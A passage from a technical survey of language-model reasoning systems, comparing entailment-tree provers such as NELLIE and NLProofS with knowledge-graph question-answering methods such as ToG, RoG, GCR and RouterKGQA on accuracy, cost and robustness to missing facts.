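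The entailment classifiers then reject a pair of premises if they estimate the likelihood of entailment to be below 0.7, and another model rejects the pair if it rates either premise as more likely false than true. The score of a proof is the lowest confidence among its steps, as in the neural theorem provers.

### From a question to a proof tree

One published example is a multiple-choice question about which rock is most useful for studying the history of living organisms: limestone, basalt, granite or marble.

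1. A separate model turns each option into a hypothesis. The first is that limestone is the most useful rock for this purpose.
2. NELLIE retrieves the 15 nearest facts. None of them entails the hypothesis, so the first rule fails.
3. The generator proposes breakdowns. One that passes the filters has two parts: limestone is a kind of sedimentary rock, and people use sedimentary rock to study the history of living things.
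4. The first part is a stored fact. Nothing in the corpus entails the second, so NELLIE breaks it down again, into the statements that fossils can be used to study the history of organisms and that sedimentary rocks contain fossils.
5. Both match stored facts, one of them in slightly different words, and the proof is complete.

This proof scores 0.96. The best proof for marble, which starts from the fact that marble is a metamorphic rock, scores 0.43, so NELLIE answers limestone. The limestone proof shows only that limestone is useful. The claim that it is the *most* useful depends on comparing the options' scores.

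NELLIE treats the opening sentences of a question as an extra fact, since some questions supply information needed to answer them. For example, one question describes cheetahs as having little genetic variation and asks what follows. NELLIE combines that description with the stored fact that a species becomes less able to adapt as its genetic variation decreases.

The search stops after ten proofs, at a depth of five, or after 180 seconds per option, so a question with four options can take up to twelve minutes. To save time, the program first checks whether both halves of any candidate match stored facts, and breaks statements down further only if no candidate passes. It also drops branches that can no longer beat the best proof so far.

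### Accuracy, proof quality and ablations

Weir, Clark and Van Durme tested NELLIE on two sets of school-science questions. Their main baseline, Entailer, also builds trees by backward chaining, but it stops when the model assigns high confidence to a statement, so its proofs do not depend on a corpus. *Diff*-Explainer selects a group of related stored facts without showing how they combine.

| System | Uses stored facts | EntailmentBank questions | WorldTree questions |
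|---|---|---|---|
| NELLIE (3 billion parameters) | yes | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Entailer (3 billion), up to three levels | no | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Entailer (3 billion), one level | no | 64.9% | 47.7% |
| Entailer (11 billion), up to three levels | no | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Entailer (11 billion), one level | no | 71.1% | 74.1% |
| *Diff*-Explainer | yes | not reported | 71.5% |

NELLIE beats the Entailer of its own size by 23 and 26 points on the two tests. Much of the 23-point margin comes from the small Entailer getting worse when it reasons in more steps, and NELLIE leads its one-level version by only 6.5 points. The larger Entailer is slightly ahead of NELLIE. Stored facts may matter most for a small model, whose own beliefs are less reliable. Both tests also suit NELLIE, since the WorldTree facts exist to support the answers to their questions.

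Weir, Clark and Van Durme read 50 of NELLIE's proof trees for questions it answered correctly and found 39 (78%) fully acceptable. Most of the others had a gap at one step. If that sample is typical, NELLIE gives the right answer with an acceptable proof on about 56% of questions. When it answers wrongly, the most common cause is that it found no proof of the correct option.

Without the templates, accuracy fell by 1 to 1.5 points, and without the retrieved facts by 3 to 4. A smaller generator produced more candidates but fewer good ones, which lowered accuracy by over 5 points. Using another language model, GPT-J, to turn the options into hypotheses lowered it by over 10, partly because GPT-J tended to turn wrong options into true statements. The filter's threshold was among the most important settings. NELLIE accepted many bad proofs when the threshold was too low and found no proofs when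 it was too high.

NELLIE's clearest advantage over an expert system is how easily it can take in new knowledge. The questions in OpenBookQA need everyday facts outside WorldTree, such as that a suit of armour is made of metal. When Weir, Clark and Van Durme added sentences stating such facts to the corpus, accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points without new rules or retraining.

### Proofs from sentences already at hand

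NELLIE has to find its facts, whereas two other systems start with a short list of sentences and reason forward from them. ProofWriter, the older of the two, is a fine-tuned T5 model with 11 billion parameters. Tafjord and colleagues trained one version to write a whole proof in a single pass and another to write one step at a time. The second version chains forward until it finds nothing new, and only then looks for the question among its conclusions.

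Both versions do well on proofs no longer than those in their training data. When trained on proofs with up to three levels and tested on proofs with five, the single-pass version was right 27.4% of the time and the step-by-step version 87.8%. The step-by-step version also did better on Birds-Electricity, a dataset with hand-written rules that neither version saw in training. It gave correct proofs for 97.0% of these questions, compared with 84.5% for the single-pass version.

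Deriving every conclusion is practical when a problem has at most about twenty, but ordinary sentences support far more. A generator that isn't given the goal then produces valid but irrelevant steps, and giving it the goal tends to make it produce invalid steps that lead there. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) introduces NLProofS, which gives the generator the goal and adds a second model to detect invalid steps.

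The second model, the verifier, gives each step a validity score between 0 and 1. Its positive training examples are steps from human-written proofs. Its negative examples are the same steps with a premise removed or replaced by an irrelevant sentence, or with a conclusion that merely copies a premise. A step's score is the average of the verifier's score and the generator's own probability. As in NELLIE, a conclusion takes the lowest score among its step and its premises, and given sentences score 1. For example, if the verifier gives a step 0.9 and the generator gives it 0.7, the step scores 0.8. If its premises are a given sentence and an earlier conclusion that scored 0.75, the new conclusion scores 0.75. If the system had already reached the same conclusion another way with a score of 0.60, the new step replaces the old one, and scores that depend on it may rise. The search starts from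 the generator's first complete proof and continues until a round of new steps improves nothing.

Yang and colleagues tested NLProofS on EntailmentBank, which contains 1,840 proof trees written by expert annotators. The table shows how often each system reproduced the expert's tree. EntailmentWriter writes the whole proof in one pass, while MetGen builds it step by step and uses extra training data.

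| Sentences supplied | EntailmentWriter (11 billion parameters) | MetGen | NLProofS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those needed | 35.3% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| 25, some irrelevant | 25.6% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 25 retrieved from a corpus of 12,000 | 2.9% | 8.6% | 6.9% |

The measure is strict, because it counts a valid tree as wrong if it differs from the expert's. Even so, the last row shows that scores depend heavily on finding the right facts. All three systems received the same single batch of retrieved sentences, while IRGR, which retrieves again as the proof grows, reached 11.8%. NELLIE also searches the corpus again for each sub-statement, so it has the same advantage.

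With 25 sentences supplied, the search added only 1.5 points, about as much as the results varied between runs, and doubled the time per problem from 2.2 to 4.4 seconds. It improved validity more. Yang and colleagues judged 100 steps from each system by hand and found 43% valid for EntailmentWriter, 65% for NLProofS without the search and 77% with it. If errors were independent, a three-step proof with a 77% chance of validity at each step would be fully valid about 46% of the time.

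They also tested which part limited the system on the validation problems. Adding the expert's steps to the generator's candidates raised the share of exact trees from 37.1% to 66.3%. Making the verifier give those steps the maximum score raised it only to 37.9%, since the verifier can't choose a step that the generator didn't propose.

All the hypotheses in EntailmentBank are true, however. On a synthetic test that also contains false and undecidable hypotheses, removing the verifier's score lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 67.0%. Training a generator only on valid proofs gives it no examples of hypotheses to reject. NELLIE has the same problem with every question, because most of the answer options are wrong.

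### A faulty step with a true conclusion

Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, collected about 1,000 breakdowns that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had written during proof searches. One of them supports the claim that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Reworded slightly, its premises are:

- The changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include its widening.
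- Erosion can change a landscape.
- The Grand Canyon is a landscape.

The step is invalid, although its premises and conclusion are all true. Another answer option, deposition (the laying down of sediment), can also change a landscape. If "deposition" replaces "erosion", all three premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false. The raters gave the step 2 out of 5.

A knowledge engineer would probably have noticed the fault, because the step, written as a general rule, would make any process that can change a landscape the best explanation for any change in it. NELLIE's generated rules have no variables, so nothing tests them on a second case. Only the learned filter can keep a persuasive but faulty pair of sentences out of a finished proof.

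The filter does let such pairs through. NELLIE proved that planting a tree will harm an ecosystem, using the facts that planting trees is a human activity and that human activity can harm an ecosystem. The second fact holds for some human activities but not all. NELLIE also proved that cutting wood with a saw requires light. It supported the claim that a saw requires light with the stored fact that seeing requires light, apparently because the entailment model treated "saw" as the past tense of "see".

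Weir, Sanders and colleagues measured how often filters make such mistakes. Their raters scored the relevance and redundancy of each premise, and its truth in the science examples, then judged whether the premises together were sufficient. Three in four breakdowns failed. The table gives results for the science examples. Precision is the share of accepted breakdowns that were sufficient, and recall is the share of sufficient breakdowns that the model accepted.

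| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| NELLIE's RoBERTa classifier | 33% | 76% |
| NELLIE's T5 model | 39% | 74% |
| GPT-4 with the raters' instructions and examples | 55% | 90% |
| RoBERTa retrained on GPT-4's judgements | 68% | 57% |

On these figures, about two thirds of what each of NELLIE's filters accepts is faulty. NELLIE uses the two filters together, which should help. The standard is also strict, and on an older collection with more lenient labels, the same filters had precisions of 68% and 72%. People don't fully agree on the standard. Two raters gave the same verdict on 79% of the breakdowns before discussing their differences, compared with 61% to 70% in earlier collections.

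The longer NELLIE searches, the more likely its filter is to accept an invalid breakdown. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts 1% of invalid breakdowns, and its errors are independent. If it checks 100 invalid breakdowns of a false hypothesis, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The premises of an accepted breakdown must still match the corpus, but the search then keeps the highest-scoring proof that survives, valid or not. NELLIE's soundness therefore depends on its filter, whereas a symbolic prover remains sound however many steps it tries.

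### Better filters and generated facts

The same group built a successor to NELLIE called TREEWISE. It replaces most of the specially trained parts with prompts to ChatGPT, recognises paraphrases of statements it has already tried, and can use Wikipedia as its corpus. GPT-4 was too slow and expensive to judge the hundreds of steps in each search, so Weir, Sanders and colleagues trained smaller filters on its judgements of 24,000 breakdowns in each of two subject areas. They compared TREEWISE with two simpler ways of producing trees, both using the new filters.

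| Question-answering accuracy | Science, WorldTree facts | Science, Wikipedia | HotpotQA, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREEWISE, new filters | 79.2% | 73.2% | 51.3% |
| TREEWISE, older filters | 72.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| One step at a time, no search | 66.4% | 56.8% | 47.5% |
| Whole tree in one pass, no search | 68.7% | 57.6% | 48.5% |

The new filters added 4 to 6 points. The search helped more on science questions, where TREEWISE led the better of the simple methods by 10.5 points with WorldTree and 15.6 with Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, it led by only 2.8 points. All the systems compared produce trees, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT would have done better by answering directly.

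Later work generates the facts as well as the rules. Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (*From Models to Microtheories*, 2024) had GPT-4 write facts that support the answers to several hundred training questions. For school science this gave 20,561 general statements, or 8,722 after they removed near-duplicates and statements that others entail. A subset of 800 could support all 744 training answers for which TREEWISE found a proof. When they added selected facts of this kind to Wikipedia, TREEWISE could trace up to 8% more answers to its sources, and accuracy rose by up to 8 points. A model wrote some of those sources, which weakens NELLIE's guarantee that proofs end in human-written facts. But a specialist can review 800 sentences once, while NELLIE writes new rules for every question.

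ProofWriter took a small step in this direction before NELLIE. Tafjord and colleagues trained a version of it to name the single facts that would each make an unprovable statement provable. It found exactly the right set in 93.5% of synthetic problems, but in only 62% for one set of hand-written electricity rules. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of this kind of reasoning in language models, still uses the task as a test.

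In ARGOS (*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, 2026), a language model supplies the missing common-sense statements and a logic solver completes the proof. A learned model no longer has to judge whether each step follows, but the added statements still have to be true. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) does not assume that everyone would accept them. It samples several sets of beliefs that different people might hold and combines them with a solver to decide which answer is more probable.

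*LogicTrack* (2026) divides the work similarly for each step of a model's reasoning. The model must state the assumptions behind the step, a solver checks the logic, and a second model judges the assumptions. In the Grand Canyon example, the missing assumption would be that any process able to change a landscape best explains why the canyon became wider. That assumption is much easier to reject once it is written down.

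## Knowledge graph questions: generating a path or searching for one

NELLIE's language model writes a new rule for each statement, and only learned filters can keep a bad rule out of a finished proof. A knowledge graph allows a stricter arrangement. Suppose someone asks which teams the father of Peyton Manning, an American football player, played for. The answer lies at the end of three relations: from Manning to his parents, from a parent to the records of a playing career, and from each record to a team. This sequence is a relation path, and it amounts to a rule that serves a single question:

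```
answer(T)  if  parent(Peyton Manning, F) and careerRecord(F, R) and team(R, T)
```

A database can run this rule exactly, so no model is needed to check whether the answer follows from the facts. Choosing the relations is the difficult part, because a well-known entity may have dozens of outgoing relations and their names seldom match the words of the question. Some systems have a language model explore the graph one relation at a time, while others have it write the whole path at once.

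### Freebase and two sets of questions

Most of this work uses Freebase, a large graph of general knowledge. A triple connects only two things, so a fact involving a player, a team and a period needs an extra node, and a question that sounds like one step often takes two. The extra nodes have no name, only an identifier such as m.0hpq5r4.

WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) has 4,737 questions from Google's search logs, each with a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for knowledge graphs. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) has 34,689 questions that combine several relations or add conditions. *RouterKGQA* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts the steps and conditions in the two test sets, and *Bounded Path Context* (Shan and Luo, 2026) counts the answers.

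| Test questions | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 63.6% | 24.2% |
| Two steps | 36.1% | 52.7% |
| Three steps or more | 0.3% | 23.2% |
| At least one extra condition | 28.7% | 66.7% |
| Average number of right answers | 10.2 | 1.9 |

Nearly two thirds of WebQSP's questions therefore require looking up only one stored relation. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) criticize such benchmarks more generally for often including questions that a system can answer directly from stored facts.

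The two usual measures, Hits@1 and F1, treat extra wrong answers differently. Hits@1, as Yuan and colleagues define it, is the share of questions for which the system gives at least one right answer. F1 combines precision, the share of the system's answers that are right, with recall, the share of right answers that it found. If a question has one right answer and the system returns that answer and three wrong ones, the question counts fully toward Hits@1. Precision is 0.25 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.4.

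### Exploring the graph one step at a time

Think-on-Graph (ToG) treats the language model as an agent that explores the graph. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (2025) describes ToG's method as an iterative beam search, in which the model picks relations and entities at each step and keeps the best few paths.

A harder version of the Manning question asks which of the father's teams has a mascot called Viktor the Viking. *RJE* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate its own search method and lists the entities its model picks in each round. A ToG-style search for the answer would go as follows.

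1. The program lists the relations attached to Peyton Manning, and the model picks the one that leads to his parents.
2. The program follows that relation, and the model keeps Archie Manning.
3. The model judges whether the path so far answers the question. It doesn't, so a second round starts from Archie Manning.
4. The model picks the relation that leads to his career records. The program returns nameless nodes, and the model keeps two of them, m.0hpq5r4 and m.0hpq5rc.
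5. In the third round, the records lead to teams.
6. The search also starts from Viktor the Viking, which is one step from the Minnesota Vikings. That team appears on both sides, so it is the answer.

If each decision takes one call to the model, a round takes three calls: one to choose relations, one to choose entities and one to judge whether the evidence is enough. The three rounds from Peyton Manning alone take nine calls.

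Plan-on-Graph (PoG) first splits the question into smaller ones and tracks which it has answered. It can also return to an earlier entity. If the model had first followed Peyton Manning's career and reached the Indianapolis Colts, PoG could detect that the question about his father was unanswered and go back. This resembles Prolog's backtracking, except that the model decides when to backtrack.

In both systems a program stores the paths exactly, so it is unclear how much of a path the model needs to see. Shan and Luo tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model without special training. Their prompts included the question, the current entity, the relations available there, and either the whole path so far, only its last few steps, or none of it. On WebQSP, F1 was 48.7 with one earlier step and 47.2 with the full path, which required more input text. On CWQ, it was 28.7 with no earlier steps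 and 27.4 with the full path. A smaller version with 4 billion parameters did best with one earlier step on both datasets. The differences are small, but they suggest that having the model reread the full path uses more tokens without improving its answers.

### Writing the whole path

Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) uses a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to turn questions into relation paths. For the Manning question, a good output would be *parents, career record, team*. A program follows the path from Peyton Manning by breadth-first search and collects everything it reaches. In a second call, a model reads the results and picks the answer. The number of calls doesn't depend on the size of the graph or the length of the path.

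The weakness of this approach is that the model writes the path without looking at the graph. It may write *father*, a sensible relation name, when the graph only has *parents*, and the program then finds nothing to follow. Such invented relations are especially common when the questions differ from those in training. LMLP had a similar problem and replaced each written step with the nearest stored fact.

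Graph-constrained reasoning, or GCR, prevents the error while the model is writing. A program first collects the paths that start from the entity in the question and stores them in a prefix tree, where paths that begin alike share a branch:

```
Peyton Manning
    parents
        Archie Manning
            career record ...
    career record
        (nameless record)
            Indianapolis Colts
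```

A language model writes a path token by token, and at each point the program allows only tokens that continue some branch of the tree. In effect, it sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

p′(token) = p(token) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

Suppose the model gives *father* a probability of 0.6, *parents* 0.3 and *career record* 0.1. Since *father* is not in the tree, it is excluded, and the other two probabilities are rescaled to 0.75 for *parents* and 0.25 for *career record*. A second, general model then reads the finished paths and answers the question.

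In GCR, a program does all the searching in advance, and the model only chooses among the results. The amount of searching grows with the length of the paths. If every entity has 50 neighbours, each one is the start of 2,500 two-step paths and 125,000 three-step paths.

The tree also guarantees only that a path exists. The path through Peyton Manning's own career record exists, but it answers a different question. Yuan and colleagues measured how often this mismatch occurs on CWQ. They had a language model turn each path back into a question, split that question and the original into smaller questions, and compared the two sets. The sets had nothing in common for 24.9% of GCR's paths and matched exactly for 10.8%.

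### Accuracy and cost on WebQSP

Yuan and colleagues ran these systems on the same copy of Freebase and defined each measure the same way for all of them. The table also includes ChatKBQA, a trained model that writes a complete formal query instead of a path, and RouterKGQA, their own system, which writes a path and searches only if the path fails. Both agents used GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Hits@1 | F1 | Model calls per question | Tokens per question | Cost per 10,000 questions |
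|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToG | 77.2 | 50.0 | 10.91 | 8,427 | $19.35 |
| PoG | 83.1 | 61.2 | 7.64 | 4,704 | $8.07 |
| RoG | 86.2 | 70.2 | 2.00 | 593 | $0.45 |
| GCR | 91.7 | 75.3 | 2.00 | 726 | $0.89 |
| ChatKBQA | 86.3 | 82.1 | 1.00 | 208 | $0.46 |
| RouterKGQA, search only | 86.1 | 70.7 | 3.31 | 1,354 | $2.57 |
| RouterKGQA | 91.2 | 86.4 | 1.15 | 613 | $0.57 |

ToG cost 43 times as much as RoG because it used 14 times as many tokens and ran on GPT-4o-mini, which cost about three times as much per token as RoG's small open model. These costs use February 2026 prices and exclude the one-time expense of training the models that generate paths.

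ToG's F1 is also low in absolute terms. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.6 without the graph, so eleven calls per question added 1.5 points. Hits@1 rose more, from 64.9 to 77.2. The difference between the measures probably comes from questions with many answers. If a search keeps three entities and a question has ten right answers, recall is at most 0.3 and F1 at most 0.46, whereas a relation path leads to all ten at once.

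Lists are rarer on CWQ, where the advantage of writing a path is less clear. PoG reached an F1 of 55.6, RoG 55.0, ToG 41.9 and GCR 62.9.

### RouterKGQA: search only when the path leads nowhere

A small trained model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in the main version) first writes a relation path and any conditions. Each condition gives a position on the path, a relation, and the value the relation must have there. For the Manning question, the path would again be *parents, career record, team*, and the condition would be that the third entity has Viktor the Viking as its *mascot*. Conditions on dates and numbers work the same way.

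The program then runs the path without its conditions. If the path returns anything, the program accepts it; otherwise, the question goes to a general model, GPT-4o-mini, for repair.

1. In one call, the general model breaks the question into plain-language steps, such as finding the father and then finding his teams.
2. The program lists all the relations that leave the starting entity. A small model that compares sentences by their vectors keeps the four relations closest to each plain-language step.
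3. The program adds these relations to the path so far, and the small model keeps the ten paths closest to the whole question.
4. In a second call, the general model picks the best three.
5. The program repeats the last three steps from the entities that these paths reach, until the paths are long enough.

The trained model's first attempt determines the length of the path. This length is a good guide even when the relations are wrong, since the Llama 2 version predicted the right length for 98.7% of WebQSP questions and 97.2% of CWQ questions. Repairing a path with d relations takes at most d + 1 calls, so the Manning question would take at most four, while a search that also has to choose among entities would take nine or more. Every path in this search exists in the graph, as in GCR, but the program doesn't have to list all the paths in advance.

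Finally, the program turns the path and its conditions into a database query. If the query returns nothing, the program drops the conditions one type at a time, first those on text, then numbers, then entities.

Repair takes two extra calls for a one-step question and three for a two-step question, so an average of 1.15 calls implies that only 5% to 8% of WebQSP questions went through repair. Tests with parts of the system removed show that repair also adds little to the score.

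| Version of RouterKGQA | WebQSP F1 | CWQ F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 86.4 | 83.8 |
| No trained path writer, search only | 70.7 | 59.3 |
| No repair | 84.7 | 82.1 |
| No repair and no conditions | 75.6 | 46.6 |

Repair adds about 1.7 points on each set, and up to 3.2 points for CWQ questions that ask for the largest or the latest of something. The conditions matter far more, because without them the system returns many wrong answers along with the right one, though Hits@1 hardly changes. RouterKGQA's lead over GCR on WebQSP therefore comes mostly from filtering. When Yuan and colleagues applied their conditions to GCR's output on WebQSP, its F1 rose from 75.3 to 84.0, but its Hits@1 fell from 91.7 to 87.1.

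Using a different general model made little difference. With Llama 2 doing the repairs, the F1 on WebQSP was 85.3. The task is easy enough for a small model because the program has already reduced it to choosing from ten paths.

The test for sending a question to repair is crude, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, because a path can reach entities in the graph and still be wrong. If the trained model had written *career record, team* for the Manning question, the path would reach Peyton Manning's own teams and the program would accept it. None of those teams has Viktor as its mascot, so the full query would return nothing, and the program would then drop the mascot condition and answer with the wrong man's teams.

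### What training contributes to the comparison

The WebQSP figures do not show that writing a path is better than searching for one, because the path-writing models had trained on questions of the same kind and the search agents had not. RoG learned from the benchmarks' training questions and the paths to their answers. RouterKGQA learned from the experts' SPARQL queries, with a separate model for each benchmark. ToG and PoG relied on prompts alone. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on thousands of Freebase questions has learned that the graph uses the label *parents*, while a general model has to find the label for each question.

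RouterKGQA's search-only version finds paths with a general model that was not trained for the task, and takes only the path length from the trained model. Its F1 on WebQSP was 70.7, about the same as RoG's, so an efficient search can make up for the missing training in RoG's case, but at nearly six times the cost.

A stronger model also changes the ranking. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, ran ToG with GPT-5.5 and got a Hits@1 of 86.2 on WebQSP and 78.0 on CWQ. RoG's published scores were 88.6 and 66.1, so ToG, the search method, was 12 points ahead on CWQ, the harder set. Most of that lead came from the model's own knowledge, since GPT-5.5 scored 79.1 on WebQSP and 74.0 on CWQ without any graph.

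Few datasets label the correct path, so training usually treats every path that reaches the answer as correct. *Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of someone's sibling. The path *sibling, nationality* is correct, but *nationality* alone usually reaches the same answer because siblings tend to share a nationality. A model trained on both paths learns to leave out the sibling step.

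Gao and colleagues address this with a small scoring model that treats all the paths to one answer as a group. At least one path in the group should score well, but not all have to. The scoring model also penalises each path in proportion to the share of wrong entities it reaches. They then trained the model that generates paths to prefer those with high scores. This raised F1 by at least 2.6% over methods that learn from every path to the answer.

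### Deleted facts: do writers or searchers lose more?

All these results assume that the graph contains the facts the question needs, but real graphs often lack some of them. *Generate-on-Graph* (GoG, 2024) introduced both a system and the standard test for this problem. The test deletes a share of the facts on the path from the question's entity to the answer, along with any other relation between the two entities that each deleted fact connects. In the 40% version, a question with a two-step path often loses at least one step. If each step disappeared independently, both would survive in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases.

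El Khatib and Difallah collected Hits@1 scores for this test, partly from the GoG paper and partly from their own runs. The agents in this table used GPT-3.5. The model with no graph has the same score throughout because deleting facts from the graph does not affect it.

| System | WebQSP, complete | WebQSP, 40% deleted | CWQ, complete | CWQ, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG (writes a path) | 88.6 | 78.2 | 66.1 | 54.2 |
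| ChatKBQA (writes a query) | 78.1 | 49.5 | 76.5 | 39.3 |
| ToG (searches) | 76.9 | 63.4 | 47.2 | 37.9 |
| PoG (searches) | 82.0 | 69.7 | 63.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-3.5 with no graph | 76.0 | 76.0 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

RoG lost 10.4 points on WebQSP and 11.9 on CWQ, ToG lost 13.5 and 9.3, and PoG lost 12.3 and 9.5. Each lost about 11 points on average, so neither generating a path nor searching for one has an advantage here. ChatKBQA lost 29 and 37 points. It depends on the database completing a single query, whereas the other three systems end with a language model that can fall back on what it learned in training. RouterKGQA also ends with a database query and would probably have the same problem, since its repair can only follow facts that are still in the database. El Khatib and Difallah did not test RouterKGQA or GCR.

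With 40% of the facts missing from the graph, ToG did worse than the same model with no graph, by 13 points on WebQSP and 16 on CWQ. A model that explores an incomplete graph tends to rely on what it finds there. A better model reduces the harm but doesn't make the graph useful again. On the incomplete graph, ToG with GPT-5.5 scored 78.6 on WebQSP and 74.1 on CWQ, while GPT-5.5 alone scored 79.1 and 74.0.

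The results differ on BRINK, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built on Wikidata, another large public graph. It deletes only facts that follow from others by a rule, so a system can still derive an answer to every question. RoG and GNN-RAG, a system that trains a neural network to find paths, had F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.79 on the complete graph and stayed at 0.62 or above on the incomplete one. The untrained search systems, which included PoG, started between 0.64 and 0.81 and fell to between 0.32 and 0.40, a loss two to three times as large as that of the trained systems. But the trained systems may have learned the longer routes from their training questions, so BRINK has the same confound as the cost comparison.

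### Which fact is missing

A single score for an incomplete graph also hides which facts matter. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, took 1,050 questions from another benchmark, KGQAGen-10k, each with a small graph of relevant facts, and removed 30% of those facts in four different ways:

- at random;
- near the question's entities but not touching the answer, such as the link from Peyton Manning to his father;
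- by relation, starting with the most frequent one;
- at the answer or one step away from it, such as the link between Viktor and the Minnesota Vikings.

They tested 13 systems. The table shows how many F1 points four of them lost with each type of removal. All four are based on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| System | F1 with all facts | Near the answer | Random | By relation | Near the question |
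|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all facts in the prompt | 85.3 | 21.3 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| GoG | 81.7 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| PoG | 79.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| ToG | 79.5 | 11.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

Facts near the answer mattered most for all 13 systems. Removing facts near the question did little harm, and some trained models improved by up to 24 points, apparently because they had fewer distracting facts to consider. For four language models that read all the facts in their prompts, removing those near the answer lowered scores by an average of 30 points on questions with several right answers and 14 points on questions with one.

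The prompt that listed every fact beat the three agents when nothing was missing, but fell behind ToG and PoG when facts near the answer were removed. More surprisingly, GoG, which prompts the model to supply missing facts from memory, lost more performance than the agents that don't. A 7-billion-parameter model may remember too little for this to help. MissDiag does not include RoG, GCR or any other system that generates a relation path, so it cannot show whether these systems depend on different facts than systems that search for a path.

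### True facts without a source

When a model supplies a missing fact, an obvious rule is to accept it only if some text states it. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) tested this rule in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*. They used GoG's benchmark, where the deleted facts are known, so each fact a system adds can be marked right or wrong.

Their system, TGComplete, searches Wikipedia articles whenever a path breaks off and extracts a candidate fact from the passages. It rejects a candidate that contradicts the graph, for example a second place of birth. Otherwise it computes

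score = 0.35 × agreement + 0.65 × support

and accepts the fact if the score is at least 0.5. *Agreement* rises from 0 to 1 with the number of articles that mention both entities together. *Support* is a language model's verdict on whether the passages state the fact: 1 for yes, 0.6 for uncertain and 0 for no. A clear yes is enough by itself, with a score of at least 0.65. An uncertain verdict contributes 0.39 and needs some agreement as well, and a clear no can never pass.

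Kang and colleagues then looked for passages supporting the facts that GoG and TGComplete had added correctly. They found none for 76% to 96% of these facts, even after searching the full text of all 6,040 articles. Many Freebase facts concern nameless records, identifiers or obscure entities that people don't write sentences about. The search accepted only evidence from a single article, so combining several articles or using tables might provide support for some of the remaining facts.

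Requiring a source made the added facts more reliable. On CWQ with 40% of facts deleted, 15.2% of TGComplete's 158 added facts exactly matched a deleted one, compared with 2.6% of GoG's 507. But the requirement also excluded true facts, which made up 24% of TGComplete's rejections on CWQ and 50% on WebQSP.

None of this had much effect on the answers. GoG answered 39.3% of the CWQ questions correctly and TGComplete 38.3%, a difference within chance for 300 questions. On WebQSP they scored 64.0% and 68.3%, which is also not a significant difference. For 95% to 97% of GoG's right answers in these tests, the added facts without a source made no difference, usually because the remaining graph already led to the answer. On CWQ, the model gave 30.5% of the right answers directly, with no path to them in the graph. A correct answer from such a system is therefore weak evidence that its chain of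 facts is sound.

### Recovering links from the rest of the graph

Explore-over-Graph (XoG) fills gaps using patterns in the graph instead of the model's memory. It splits the question into smaller ones, as PoG does, and searches in rounds, but it also adds candidates that a plain search could not reach.

The first addition concerns relations. If Peyton Manning's link to his parents is missing, the relation *parents* does not appear among his relations at all. XoG therefore looks at what other entities of the same type have, and scores each relation by its share of all the relations on that type:

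score(relation, entity) = count of the relation on entities of this type / count of all relations on entities of this type

People in Freebase often have a *parents* relation, so *parents* becomes a candidate. On average there are about 98 candidates, too many for one prompt, so the model chooses from random groups of 30 and then chooses again from the ones it picked.

The second addition is a ranked list of candidate entities. Given Peyton Manning and *parents*, XoG ranks possible parents with ComplEx, the model that scores triples from vectors, and the language model picks from the top of the list. El Khatib and Difallah trained ComplEx on the incomplete graph.

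The statistics by type help greatly when facts are missing from the graph. On WebQSP, when the model chose only from relations attached to the starting entity, its choices included the right one for 80.2% of questions on the complete graph, 35.0% with 40% of the facts deleted and 10.5% with 80% deleted. With the added relations, the figures were 78.0%, 77.9% and 77.0%.

The vectors matter more for the final answer. With GPT-3.5 and 40% of the facts deleted, XoG scored 77.6 on WebQSP and 55.7 on CWQ, 7.9 and 2.0 points above PoG. Removing the vectors lowered the WebQSP score to 62.0, while removing the statistics by type lowered it to 73.8. The full system was only 1.6 points above GPT-3.5 with no graph on both datasets. With GPT-5.5, XoG scored 83.8 on WebQSP and 75.9 on CWQ, 4.7 and 1.9 points above the model alone.

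XoG also used 33% fewer tokens than PoG on the damaged WebQSP graph, because it found a link early where PoG searched for another route. It took about 12 seconds per question, including 0.3 seconds for the vectors. Training took five hours on one graphics processor. Most of its errors were failures to find the right link. With 80% of the facts deleted, nothing XoG retrieved contained the answer in 93% of the WebQSP questions it got wrong.

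Wang, Wang and Yu (2026) introduced GraSP in *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting*. A trained neural network turns the whole neighbourhood of the question's entity into vectors, a small language model uses them to pick relevant entities, and a larger one answers the question. GraSP doesn't try to restore individual links. With GPT-5.2 as the larger model and 40% of the facts deleted, it scored 83.9 on WebQSP and 68.6 on CWQ, compared with 78.1 and 61.4 for GoG and 70.2 and 59.2 for ToG.

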